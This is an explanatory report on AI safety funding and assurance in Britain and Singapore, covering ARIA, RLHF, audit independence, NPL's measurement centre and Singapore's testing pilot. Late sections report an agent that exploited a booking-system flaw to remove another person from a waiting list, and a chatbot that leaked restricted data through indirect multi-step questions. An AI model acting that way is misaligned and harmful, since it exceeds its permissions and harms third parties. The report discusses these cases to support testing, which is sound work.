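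The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds risky research and also backs the Alignment Project, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on safety guarantees for AI. Under the original plan, people would write a mathematical model of the world and a statement of what counts as safe. An AI system would then propose an action together with a proof, and a much simpler program would check the proof. This approach was meant to avoid having to prove anything about the inside of a neural network.

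ARIA had electricity grids in mind as one use. A grid operator might demand a proof that the next day's plan has less than a one in 100,000 chance of causing a blackout. If the proof is verified, the operator need not trust the AI that wrote it. But if the model of the world assumes that wind power never drops by more than 30 per cent in an hour, and a storm cuts it by half, the grid may fail even though the proof is correct. The method therefore suits grids and factories much better than chatbots that give personal advice, because engineers already have good equations for grids and factories.

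ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that Safeguarded AI supports specialists in formal verification (proving that software meets its specification) and in fitting AI into organisations. ARIA originally placed the programme in a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI". It now lists it under "Trust Everything, Everywhere", which covers much more than proofs about AI and includes a newer programme called Scaling Trust.

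The two British programmes differ in who could use their results first. A grid operator could adopt a proof checker without help from OpenAI or Google. Most alignment methods have to be applied during a model's training, so they make little difference unless a large developer adopts them.

### Whether safety research also speeds up AI

A method that makes AI do what people want also makes it more useful, which attracts customers, money and competitors. Safety research could therefore hasten the arrival of the powerful systems it is meant to prepare for. Both sides of this argument use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as their example. Geoffrey Irving, later UK AISI's chief scientist, played an important early part in establishing RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind.

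RLHF works in three steps. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model then learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts those choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This has the same form as the equation CAISI used to compare models with tasks. If answer A scores two points higher than B, people should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. In the last step, further training pushes the original model towards answers with high scores.

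The same equation covers both safety and usefulness. The model learns to refuse requests for instructions on making poison if people mark down answers that provide them, and to write clear summaries if people prefer those. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, whose success led other companies to spend far more on AI.

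Critics conclude that safety researchers helped to start the race they feared. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, replied in 2023 that cruder methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, would have worked nearly as well, so the product would have come soon anyway. This can't be tested. The benefit of RLHF is clearer, because Resolution still calls it the main alignment technique in use, which means that many of today's safeguards depend on it. RLHF probably did lead to useful chatbots somewhat sooner, and it is hard to name a method that made them safer without making them more attractive.

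A related worry is that general improvements in capability can be mistaken for progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues gave dozens of language models a capability score each, based on general tests such as those of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how closely these scores correlated with the models' results on safety tests. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order on both. Many safety tests, including popular ones for truthfulness, had a high correlation with capability. Others did not, and more capable models tended to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge.

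The study recommends that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable. This is good advice for a public fund, because companies already have good reason to pay for general capability. But a property that correlates strongly with capability can still be important. A hospital needs accurate answers whether they come from safety research or from a bigger model. The correlation also describes a particular group of models, and a new technique could change it. It also doesn't show whether safety research makes capability grow faster, since the correlation would look the same if capability improved safety but safety research had no effect on capability.

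None of UK AISI's five selection criteria covers whether a project would do more for safety than for capability. Sponsors may consider this under "relevance", but applicants were not told to address it. The answer would differ between grants. The study of test awareness mostly helps people to catch bad behaviour. The Stanford project might make training both more predictable and faster, and a company could adopt the faster part and ignore the rest. That risk seems acceptable for £1 million or less of university research, because large developers already work hard on faster training and a small team is unlikely to change the overall pace much. A breakthrough could have a larger effect, and UK AISI could prepare for one by reviewing results for misuse before publication, as Resolution plans to do.

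### Company money and independence

The companies that help fund the Alignment Project have a stake in its findings. They would benefit from cheap new safety methods and from research that made their products look controllable, but much less from convincing evidence that nobody can make the next generation of models safe.

OpenAI says its money does not influence selection and only funds more of the projects that reviewers had already approved. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about a dozen projects. UK AISI's rules leave more room for influence than OpenAI's statement suggests, because they allow "certain funders" to score applications using their own additional methods. The rules don't name those funders, and OpenAI may not be one of them.

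The project also has links to AI companies through its advisers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the advisory board includes Zico Kolter, who is on OpenAI's board. UK AISI lists another adviser as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, with which the institute has a research agreement. Advisers with industry experience know which problems matter in practice, and a board without them would probably give worse advice. However, they may also share the industry's assumptions about which approaches are worth trying.

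Irving considers those assumptions a serious problem. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of culture and "a dose of groupthink". When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the best safety research belonged inside companies, a view he now calls "a bad take". By his argument, the Alignment Project is most valuable when it pays for economists, mathematicians and others whose ideas companies would not pursue themselves. Two leading economic theorists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, have a grant to study the rules and incentives around AI systems.

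Irving and other members of UK AISI's alignment team have left to start Resolution. They hope to raise $100–150 million at first, roughly three to four times the Alignment Project's total. They chose not to join an AI company, partly because they might find only obstacles to alignment, and it is easier to raise the alarm from outside. But they expect that developers may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who lack strong security. A university department would find such security even harder to afford. UK AISI has priority access to leading models, so it can study things that its own grant holders cannot.

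Governments need to take particular care when companies donate their own products. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in credits to a new government AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and the government is contributing £100 million. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, because the companies set the price. The lab also can't spend them on a competitor's model. If it builds its methods around the two companies' products, it may find it awkward to publish unfavourable findings about them or to switch later.

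Company money is therefore less of a concern for some research. OpenAI has no stake in how a theorem about optimisers turns out, but it does have a stake in a study of whether its own safeguards work. Where possible, public money alone should pay for that kind of study. For the rest, £5.6 million is probably worth accepting. UK AISI could make accepting it easier to defend by publishing who paid for each project, which funders scored it and whether any of them can delay publication.

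## Britain's Centre for AI Measurement and the market for outside checks on AI

Alignment research may take years to reach a product, but a hospital choosing AI software now needs it checked before then. The British government would like private firms to do much of that checking. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then ran AI policy, published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, meaning checks by a firm that neither built the system nor uses it. The government has since paid for a measurement centre at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and convened a consortium to turn AI assurance into a profession. It hopes the checks will make other companies more willing to adopt AI, and that the firms doing them will grow into a large industry.

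### What the roadmap found wrong

Buyers who can't judge an AI product themselves might hire an outside checker, but the UK government found that they can't easily judge the quality of the checkers. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but no organisation accredited by UKAS issued any of them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. For example, a faulty measure of fairness could make a biased recruitment tool appear fair.

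Skilled staff are scarce. Someone who audits a lending model may need to understand statistics, discrimination law and how banks decide on loans. The Alan Turing Institute studied auditors' skills for DSIT and found that firms train their own staff, because outside courses cost too much or have little practical use.

Auditors also struggle to get information from their clients, who worry about their trade secrets. An auditor may need the training data to find out whether a model learned from biased records, but documents may be enough to show who is allowed to change the model. Some clients hand over more than the auditor needs, which creates a security risk. One technical solution is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where an outsider can run tests without seeing everything inside. UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one.

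To address these problems, the government planned a consortium to write a code of ethics, list the skills auditors need and work out what information each kind of check requires. It also planned to spend £11 million through the AI Assurance Innovation Fund on new ways of testing highly capable AI, because private investors had little incentive to pay for them. According to the roadmap, Singapore was already pairing AI users with specialist testers.

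### Why the government started with people

DSIT considered three ways to raise quality. It could support certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use (such as bias audits), or having UKAS accredit whole firms. It left the certification of AI products out of scope. A hospital might therefore learn that a competent person had checked its software, but the scheme would not certify the software itself.

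An examiner needs a settled standard to certify a process against, but standards for AI testing are new and few firms use them. Checkers also combine tests differently for each client, and small firms might not be able to afford certification. Accrediting firms would be difficult too, because their work is so varied that one set of requirements would hardly fit them all. A code of ethics can be written before anyone agrees on the right test. The government also had a precedent in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for cyber security. techUK expects auditing, the most mature part of the market, to be the first specialism with its own certificate.

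This is a reasonable place to begin, but it postpones the harder problem of developing standards, whose absence counted against the alternatives. The profession will need those standards too, because a skills framework has to say which methods an auditor should know, and a well-trained auditor can't do much with a bad test. Accreditation has also progressed since the roadmap, which described a UKAS pilot for bodies that certify how companies manage AI. In January 2026 UKAS granted BSI the world's first accreditation for certifying AI, according to BMTA, a trade association for measurement and testing.

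### The consortium's first months

The government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads the consortium. The other members are UKAS, BSI, NPL, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body) and two independent experts. techUK runs an industry advisory group alongside the consortium, which has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

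By the end of that year it is supposed to deliver a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a process for registering practitioners, and requirements on access to information. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* adds recommendations on data standards, compatibility with American and European rules, and the profession's future.

The roadmap was a year old in September 2026, when the consortium had existed for less than four months. techUK's *One year on* (2026), published ahead of a meeting on 28 September, described the code, the framework and the information map as "underway". The sector still had no agreed list of skills and no professional body to uphold standards. The government had been slow to set up the consortium, but the consortium was not behind schedule, since its first deliverables are due in mid-2027.

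Some consortium members have a commercial interest in the result. Before it took charge of the consortium, BCS had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and it already offers a certificate in building AI ethically. BSI, which sells audits, will help define what makes an auditor competent. Both know the subject well, and excluding them would deprive the consortium of that expertise. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the independent experts are better placed to object if the entry requirements start to favour the organisations that sell the training.

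### 524 firms and £1 billion

The government's figures for the market's size come from a study it commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that 524 firms supply AI assurance in Britain. They employ about 12,600 people and generate £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly the value of what firms produce minus what they buy to produce it.

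| Type of supplier | Firms |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, which also do other work | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters, which use AI themselves | 33 |

Companies that build AI are the biggest group. The 84 specialists contribute £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the £1.01 billion total. Some of the diversified firms probably do independent checks too, so the third-party share could be higher, but the roadmap calls it "relatively small". The total is therefore a poor guide to how much independent checking goes on. In focus groups with 35 people, participants said they wouldn't trust assurance that came only from a developer with a profit to make.

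The number of firms is also uncertain. The roadmap gives 524 in its foreword and 161 "UK-based assurance firms" a few paragraphs later, without explaining the difference. The smaller number may reflect a narrower definition. DSIT also reports that the number of specialist firms rose from 17 to 84 in two years, but the 17 came from a different study, which may account for part of the rise.

### What £18.8 billion would require

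The roadmap projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Starting from £1.01 billion in 2024, that means eleven years of growth at about 30 per cent a year:

(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 0.30

The original study, Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*, projected £6.53 billion by 2035 if growth continued at the rate of the previous five years, which works out at about 18 or 19 per cent a year. Ten months after DSIT published that forecast, the roadmap gave a figure nearly three times as high. The higher figure applies only if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed, and the roadmap doesn't show the calculation or say how much adoption it assumes. It is also unclear whether £18.8 billion is a minimum or a maximum, because the roadmap says "over £18.8 billion" while the ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's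 *Wednesday 3rd September 2025* (2025) says "as much as".

Other forecasts vary just as widely. The Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* forecasts a similar sum for 2030. If it measures the same thing, the market would have to grow by more than 60 per cent a year to reach that sum.

Growth of 30 per cent a year is possible in a field expanding this fast. According to the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, the value added by Britain's AI sector rose from £3.7 billion in 2022 to £11.8 billion in 2024. Assurance was then about a twelfth of that size. If assurance reached £18.8 billion and was still a twelfth of the AI sector, the sector would be worth around £220 billion.

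Staffing is another way to test the forecast. Each worker in AI assurance produced about £80,000 of value in 2024. At that rate, producing £18.8 billion would take about 234,000 people, nearly three times as many as the whole AI sector employed that year, and the roadmap already reports a shortage of workers. AI systems could take over much of the testing and raise output per worker, but they might also lower the price of checks so much that the market never reaches its projected value.

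The size of the assurance market is a doubtful measure of success because it counts spending on checks, and cheap checks would benefit buyers. NIST's face recognition tests are free to enter and would barely register in figures like these, although they give buyers more information than many paid audits could.

### NPL's contract and its targets

NPL's Centre for AI Measurement is meant to improve the tests. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the public contract notice, values the contract at £10.5 million before tax, from April 2026 to March 2030. DSIT chose NPL without a competition, saying that for technical reasons there was no reasonable alternative. NPL must create new testing tools faster and study how to evaluate AI, especially highly capable systems. It must also help companies develop and verify assurance products, and share what it learns.

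The centre belongs to the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. If so, the centre's budget would leave about half a million pounds for everyone else, including companies that had hoped for grants to build testing tools. The roadmap had promised a first round of applications in spring 2026, yet in September techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". NPL may pass on some of its budget, since its *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* mentions "future funding and support opportunities".

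In September, during the centre's first year, NPL opened a call for evidence to help decide which testing problems to tackle first, with responses due by 9 October. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, noted that the questionnaire covered gaps in testing and where public support would help, but had no separate category for media, sport or culture. NPL set the centre's official launch for 10 November. One planned talk was titled "AI measurement protocols in action", so some methods may be close to use. NPL had published a report with five principles for AI assurance in March, before the contract began.

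The contract notice sets these minimum targets:

| Activity | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Research outputs | 3 a year |
| Events or other external engagements | 3 a year |
| Joint research projects or industry events | 3 in total |
| Training or outreach for schools, small firms or communities | 3 |

NPL could meet all of these targets without improving any test. Three papers on a method that nobody uses would meet the research target for a year, while a method adopted by every hospital in Britain would count as only one of the three outputs required. The third target can be met with industry events instead of joint research, and three events would be enough. Over four years the research minimum is twelve outputs, or £875,000 each if the money paid for nothing else.

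The full contract may contain requirements that the notice leaves out. Low minimums are also easy to verify, and it would be unfair to demand wide adoption in the first year. But DSIT could have set a requirement closer to the purpose of a measurement institute. For example, NPL could give two laboratories the same product and test method and report whether their results agreed. Later, NPL could count the firms that use the method and the faults it finds that older tests missed.

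### What measurement science adds to a test score

Crick explains that, along with a score, a buyer needs to know the test conditions, the uncertainty in the result and how far the result applies elsewhere. Uncertainty is the easiest of these to show with numbers.

Suppose a hospital is comparing two products that summarise medical letters. A tester gives each product 200 letters and marks every summary right or wrong. One product gets 86 per cent right and the other 82 per cent. If the letters are a random sample of those the hospital receives, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

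1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of correct summaries and n is the number of letters. The margin is about 5 percentage points for each product and about 7 for the difference between them. The observed difference is 4 points, so the test hasn't shown which product is better. The tester would need about 650 letters for each product for a 4-point difference to exceed the margin, or usually fewer if both products summarised the same letters.

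More letters don't remove every source of doubt. The score may also change with the wording of the instructions or the person who marks the summaries. Say that the standard uncertainty is 2.5 points from the choice of letters, 2 from the wording and 1.5 from the markers. If these are independent, measurement scientists combine them by adding their squares:

√(2.5² + 2² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.5

Doubling this gives a margin of about 7 points. With a hundred times as many letters, the first component would shrink to 0.25, but the margin would still be about 5 points. The tester would do better to spend the money on clearer marking rules.

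Uncertainty also affects which products pass. If the hospital requires 85 per cent, a product whose true rate is 82 per cent will pass a 200-letter test about 16 per cent of the time, but will almost never pass a 2,000-letter test. A test that is too short can therefore let in the poor products that drive good ones out of a market.

The calculation covers only the errors someone has thought to estimate. If the letters came from a London teaching hospital and the buyer is a rural clinic, the true figure may lie well outside the margin. Physical measurements also have a common reference, so a shop's scales and a laboratory's can both be checked against the kilogram. There is no equivalent for fairness or the quality of a summary, and NPL will probably find defining them harder than doing the arithmetic.

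Hoffmann, who heads the centre, reports in *Getting the Measure of AI* that experts want to move from measuring models to measuring their effects in the real world. Buyers need to know about these effects, but measuring them makes the task harder still, because no two hospitals have the same staff and patients and so the results are difficult to repeat.

### When the company under test pays the tester

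A vendor can exploit uncertainty in test results without anyone lying. The vendor of the 82 per cent product could hire five testing firms, each using its own 200 letters, and publish only the best result. It would have a nearly 60 per cent chance of at least one pass. Testing firms also have an incentive to pass their clients, because a client who fails may go elsewhere next time. The outside auditors that six American companies have promised to appoint under the White House Accord will have the same incentive.

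The roadmap lists four barriers to a good market, but does not include auditors' dependence on their clients. The consortium's code of ethics is supposed to include standards of independence, but it will be voluntary. Registration would give the code more force if buyers insisted on registered auditors and auditors could be removed from the register. UKAS examines an audit firm's impartiality before accrediting it, though the client still pays the firm's fees.

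Financial auditors have faced this problem for much longer. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for other services, including consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. A 2002 US law banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor and created a public body to inspect audit firms. Britain requires large listed companies to put their audit out to tender at least every ten years and change auditor at least every twenty.

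These rules are worth copying in part. DSIT found that AI assurance suppliers sell both advice on managing AI and tools for testing it, so a firm could easily end up auditing a system it had helped to design. A ban on doing both for the same client would be simple to put in a code. But the rules haven't prevented every failure. KPMG audited the British contractor Carillion for 19 years until its collapse in 2018, and the regulator later fined KPMG £21 million. Financial audit also has legal backing and agreed standards that AI assurance lacks. Auditors work from accounting standards, and the law requires large companies to have an audit and publish the result, whereas an AI vendor can usually keep a bad report private.

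A stronger remedy is to change who hires the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In the experiment, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors then reported far fewer false passes, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

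An AI version could use a levy on vendors to pay for audits, with NPL repeating a random sample. Assigning auditors at random would sometimes send a medical product to a firm that knows little about medicine, so the pool would have to be divided by specialism. Insurers might offer a simpler route, because an insurer that hires the auditor directly loses money if a bad product passes. techUK reports that insurers have begun to consider assurance when they decide on cover. In either case, repeat checks would be useful only if the inspectors knew how much two honest results could differ, and NPL's centre could supply that kind of figure.

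## Singapore's scheme pairing AI users with specialist testers

Singapore's scheme started with AI products that companies were already using, whereas Britain's plan for AI assurance starts with the people who do the checking. In 2025 Singapore's government brought together 17 organisations that had AI applications and 16 firms that specialise in testing them, and it has since made the scheme permanent. The organisations get practical help, the testing firms get experience and possible customers, and officials learn which methods work. Participants can keep their test results secret, so outsiders learn less.

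### AI Verify and its foundation

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries, released AI Verify in 2022. It consists of a framework for assessing an AI system against 11 principles, such as fairness and human oversight, and software that runs some of the tests. IMDA designed it for traditional AI, which typically predicts a number or a category. A bank could use it to check whether a lending model turns down one group more often than another.

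On 7 June 2023 the government launched the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, to get companies and programmers to help develop such tools, according to Bird & Bird's *AI as a digital asset*. It had about 200 member organisations by 2025. Some members hoped to sell in the market they were helping to shape. Aicadium, the AI centre of the state investor Temasek, said in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* that it was committed to developing third-party test laboratories.

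Chatbots needed different testing tools because they can answer the same question in many different ways, so the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, free software for testing language models and the applications built on them. IMDA also matched its framework to NIST's generative AI profile so that companies operating in both countries can meet their obligations more easily, according to the foundation.

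### Why a good model can make a bad application

The US and British government centres that examine advanced AI mostly test models, but a hospital or airport buys an application, which combines a model with instructions, company documents, filters and other software. Any of these parts can fail. For example, a capable model can still send a traveller to the wrong gate if the airport's list of gates is out of date.

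In *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, the testing firm Resaro found that the same model could pass or fail tests of whether it invents facts, depending on the subject and on how the surrounding system worded its instructions. Most published safety tests would miss such differences. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) points out that one well-known test asks multiple-choice questions, which is not how people use a chatbot.

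### How the pilot worked

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation announced the Global AI Assurance Pilot in Paris in February 2025, and testing ran from March to May. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), every application had to use a language model or similar system and be in use or intended for use. The tester had to be independent of the organisations that built and used the application, and test the whole application. Some participants found their own partners, and the foundation matched the rest. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore, and the others came from eight places, including France, Britain and the United States.

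Each organisation decided which risks mattered most. The table gives some examples.

| Organisation | Application | A risk it wanted to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Changi General Hospital | Summarises colonoscopy reports | Wrong facts or follow-up advice |
| Changi Airport Group | Answers travellers' questions | Refusing questions it could answer |
| Standard Chartered | Drafts emails to wealthy clients | Breaking rules on investment advice |
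| MIND Interview | Screens job candidates | Unfair bias |
| Fourtitude | Handles customer service in Malaysia | Offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities |
| CheckMate | Checks messages for scams | Attackers making it label a fraud as genuine |

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation charged nothing for guidance or introductions. At least some testers also worked for free, since the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) warns that testers who have done so before may now want paid work. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds.

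### A hospital's summaries of colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital's application reads the doctor's report on a colonoscopy and the laboratory's report on any tissue removed. It uses a version of Anthropic's Claude to pick out eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps. It then follows American guidelines to recommend when the patient should have the next examination. A patient who should return in three years but is told to return in ten could develop cancer in the meantime.

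The hospital already used an automatic score for the quality of its summaries, and wanted to know whether the score was reliable enough to replace a human check of every case. Such scores can give all facts equal weight, but a summary with the wrong number of polyps may be useless even if everything else is right.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the testing firm SoftServe split the task into steps. The hospital supplied about 100 old reports without patients' names, and its specialists wrote down the correct facts and recommendation for each. Staff also changed the application's instructions so that it listed its eight facts in a form a program could read. SoftServe then wrote programs to make four checks:

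1. Do the application's facts match the specialists' facts?
2. Does its recommendation match theirs?
3. Are its facts consistent with one another? If it found no adenomas (a type of polyp), for example, it should not give a size for the largest one.
4. Does its recommendation follow from its own facts under the guidelines?

These checks help locate a fault. Wrong facts show that the application has misread the report, while a wrong recommendation based on correct facts shows that it has misapplied the guidelines. None of the checks needs another AI model to judge the answer.

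The scores are confidential, but the hospital and SoftServe published some lessons. The application sometimes made the right recommendation from wrong facts. This can easily happen under the American guidelines, which generally recommend a three-year interval both for a patient with five to ten small adenomas and for one with any adenoma of 10 millimetres or more. Suppose a patient has six adenomas, the largest 12 millimetres across, and the application reads that size as 8. The recommendation is still three years, so a test of recommendations alone would miss the mistake. If the patient had only two adenomas, the same mistake would change the recommendation to seven to ten years.

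SoftServe also thought extracting the facts one at a time was more accurate than asking for all eight at once. It suggested that the application quote the passage behind each fact and send doubtful cases to a person. The hospital changed the instructions for the test, but is not known to have made any other changes.

A sample of 100 is also small for a medical product. Even if the application had made no mistakes, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, because a system with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of getting all 100 cases right. For a hospital with 5,000 such patients a year, that would mean 150 wrong summaries. SoftServe suggested checking 1,000 cases. If the application still made no mistakes, the highest plausible error rate would fall to about 0.3 per cent, or 15 wrong summaries a year.

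### What the testers found difficult

Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running the tests "the easy part" and said that choosing them was harder. Changi Airport, for example, had to test its chatbot for unnecessary refusals as well as offensive answers, because a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score for avoiding offensive answers.

Even a well-chosen test may have no agreed pass mark. The testing firm PRISM Eval sent the airport's chatbot about 27,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and measured the average number of steps needed to get one. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), the industry has no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot, so the airport had to judge the result by its own expectations.

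Getting realistic test data was the most common practical problem, affecting 13 of the 17 applications. Testers used ready-made question sets for only five, mainly to check general risks such as offensive language. Old company records often needed new labels or had to have personal details removed, so many testers invented data. Guardrails AI, the airport's other tester, simulated about 100 conversations on each topic with imaginary travellers. Simulations can cover unusual questions with little effort, but they can miss things real travellers do that the designers never thought of.

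Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, too few to find rare failures. In an article included in the pilot report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI wrote that about 10,000 prompts would catch a failure that happens 0.01 per cent of the time with 99.99 per cent confidence. That is a mistake. The chance of seeing such a failure at least once in 10,000 independent prompts is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63 per cent

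Reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000 prompts. A buyer who relied on the lower figure would be far too confident in a clean result.

Testers had so many answers to mark that they used one AI model to judge another's answers in 14 of the 17 applications. Human reviewers took part in 13, often to check the AI judge. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its judges matched what the airport wanted. PwC, which also tested applications in the pilot, warned that a judge may be biased if it and the application use models from the same family, though PwC had not seen this happen.

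A hypothetical example shows why human checks remain necessary. A chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The AI judge catches 80 per cent of the wrong answers but also rejects 4 per cent of the correct ones. It therefore flags 40 wrong answers and 38 correct ones, giving a measured error rate of 7.8 per cent when the true rate is 5 per cent. The developer then improves the chatbot until only 10 answers are wrong. The judge now flags 8 wrong answers and about 40 correct ones, a measured rate of 4.8 per cent. The true error rate has fallen by 80 per cent but the measured rate by less than 40 per cent, and most of the answers the judge still flags are correct.

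### The permanent sandbox

On 7 July 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation turned the pilot into the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. Organisations can apply at any time. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the foundation introduces them to testers, and the two sides negotiate their own terms, finish within three months and publish a case study. According to the 2025 rules, IMDA and the foundation were working towards paying part of the testers' fees, and doing the tests in Singapore would count towards eligibility.

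Unlike some regulatory sandboxes, this one gives companies no relief from legal penalties. Regulators may observe unless the participant objects, and nobody certifies the application at the end.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 sandbox cases published in 2026, in addition to the 17 from the pilot. Three organisations from the pilot, including Changi General Hospital, took part again, each with a different tester. They presumably found the pilot useful, although three is a small number.

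One of the 2026 cases includes results. City Developments, a property company, has a chatbot that gives managers figures on housing, hotels, offices and finance. Each manager is allowed to see only some of this information. The testing firm Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different permissions to look for leaks between four areas of the business, and checked whether rewording a question changed the answer.

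The AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* reports that the chatbot blocked direct requests for forbidden data but sometimes revealed the data when an indirect question followed several legitimate ones. It also gave inconsistent figures, although the published example, average lease lengths of 0.02 and 0.0177 years for the same property, could just be rounding. The chatbot also answered "unknown" when the figure existed.

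City Developments fixed both problems, and Knovel tested the chatbot again. The leak had gone and the figures were consistent, but the stricter controls had made the chatbot less transparent. It no longer explained how it reached its answers, which it had done properly before. The work took about 50 hours of City Developments' time and 240 of Knovel's.

### From chatbots to agents

IMDA used the pilot's lessons in a voluntary guide to testing. The May 2025 draft covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to malicious prompts. The first full version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, came out in January 2026 and covers five. It also advises on how much to test and what score is good enough, two questions pilot participants had struggled with.

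Only three of the pilot applications used AI agents, but agents have since become a much bigger concern. IMDA published a framework for governing them in January 2026 and followed it on 14 October with a second starter kit, which covers testing them. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 companies that use or test AI, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

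The agent kit has four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Testers have to examine the agent's actions as well as the outcome. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an Australian agent that was told to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the agent got a booking could have passed it.

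### Accredited testers, but no formal standard

Pilot participants asked for a way to identify competent testers. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said that organisations "naturally ask the question: who can I trust as a tester?", according to The Edge Singapore. The foundation announced an accreditation programme in May 2026 and named the first five firms on 14 October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

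The British government chose not to start by accrediting firms, partly because their work is so varied. Singapore deals with this variety by accrediting each firm only for particular kinds of test. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts one year and does not mean that a firm can test every type of system. The AI Verify Foundation charges no fee. It checks a firm's technical skill, finances, capacity and track record, and also requires "a commitment of business activity in Singapore", according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The business commitment serves the local economy and has little to do with whether a firm is good at testing.

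All five firms were also testers in the pilot, and four of them carried out nine of the 13 sandbox cases published in 2026. Experience in the scheme probably helped them qualify, and the foundation had good opportunities to see how they worked. But the foundation, which wants the testing market to grow, now also decides who is competent to serve it. Clients still choose the testers, so accreditation does not remove a paid tester's incentive to please them.

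The scheme has not yet led to a formal standard for testing applications. The starter kits are voluntary, and two accredited firms could still test the same chatbot differently. Since February 2025, the Singapore Accreditation Council, a separate body, has run a programme for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. A company can meet that standard without showing that a particular application gives correct answers.

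### Help for users, customers for testers

Singapore is open about its commercial aims. An IMDA official listed them as removing barriers to adoption, informing future standards and supporting a "viable AI assurance market", as quoted in IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*. The Economic Development Board, which attracts investment to Singapore, published news of the accreditation programme on its website. Chee describes the new tools as part of an effort to make the country known worldwide as a place to test AI safety.

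The scheme has helped AI users. City Developments found and closed a leak, and a Changi Airport manager said in Guardrails AI's *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025) that the tester's report had highlighted areas needing improvement. Testing firms also benefit, because they can refine their methods on live products without having to persuade a client to give them access.

The evidence that the scheme increases adoption is weaker. Sixteen of the 17 pilot applications were already in use, seven of them with limited groups or as trial versions, so a lack of outside testing had not prevented their release. It may have prevented wider use of some, but the foundation has not published figures on how many expanded afterwards. It is also unclear how many testers won paying customers. The published accounts of the hospital, airport and property cases list hours of work but no fees.

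Cost could be an obstacle without subsidies or free work. At an illustrative rate of S$150 an hour, the typical pilot test would cost S$7,500 to S$15,000 and the City Developments case S$43,500. A bank can easily afford that for an important product, but a start-up may not be able to, especially if it has to retest after each major change.

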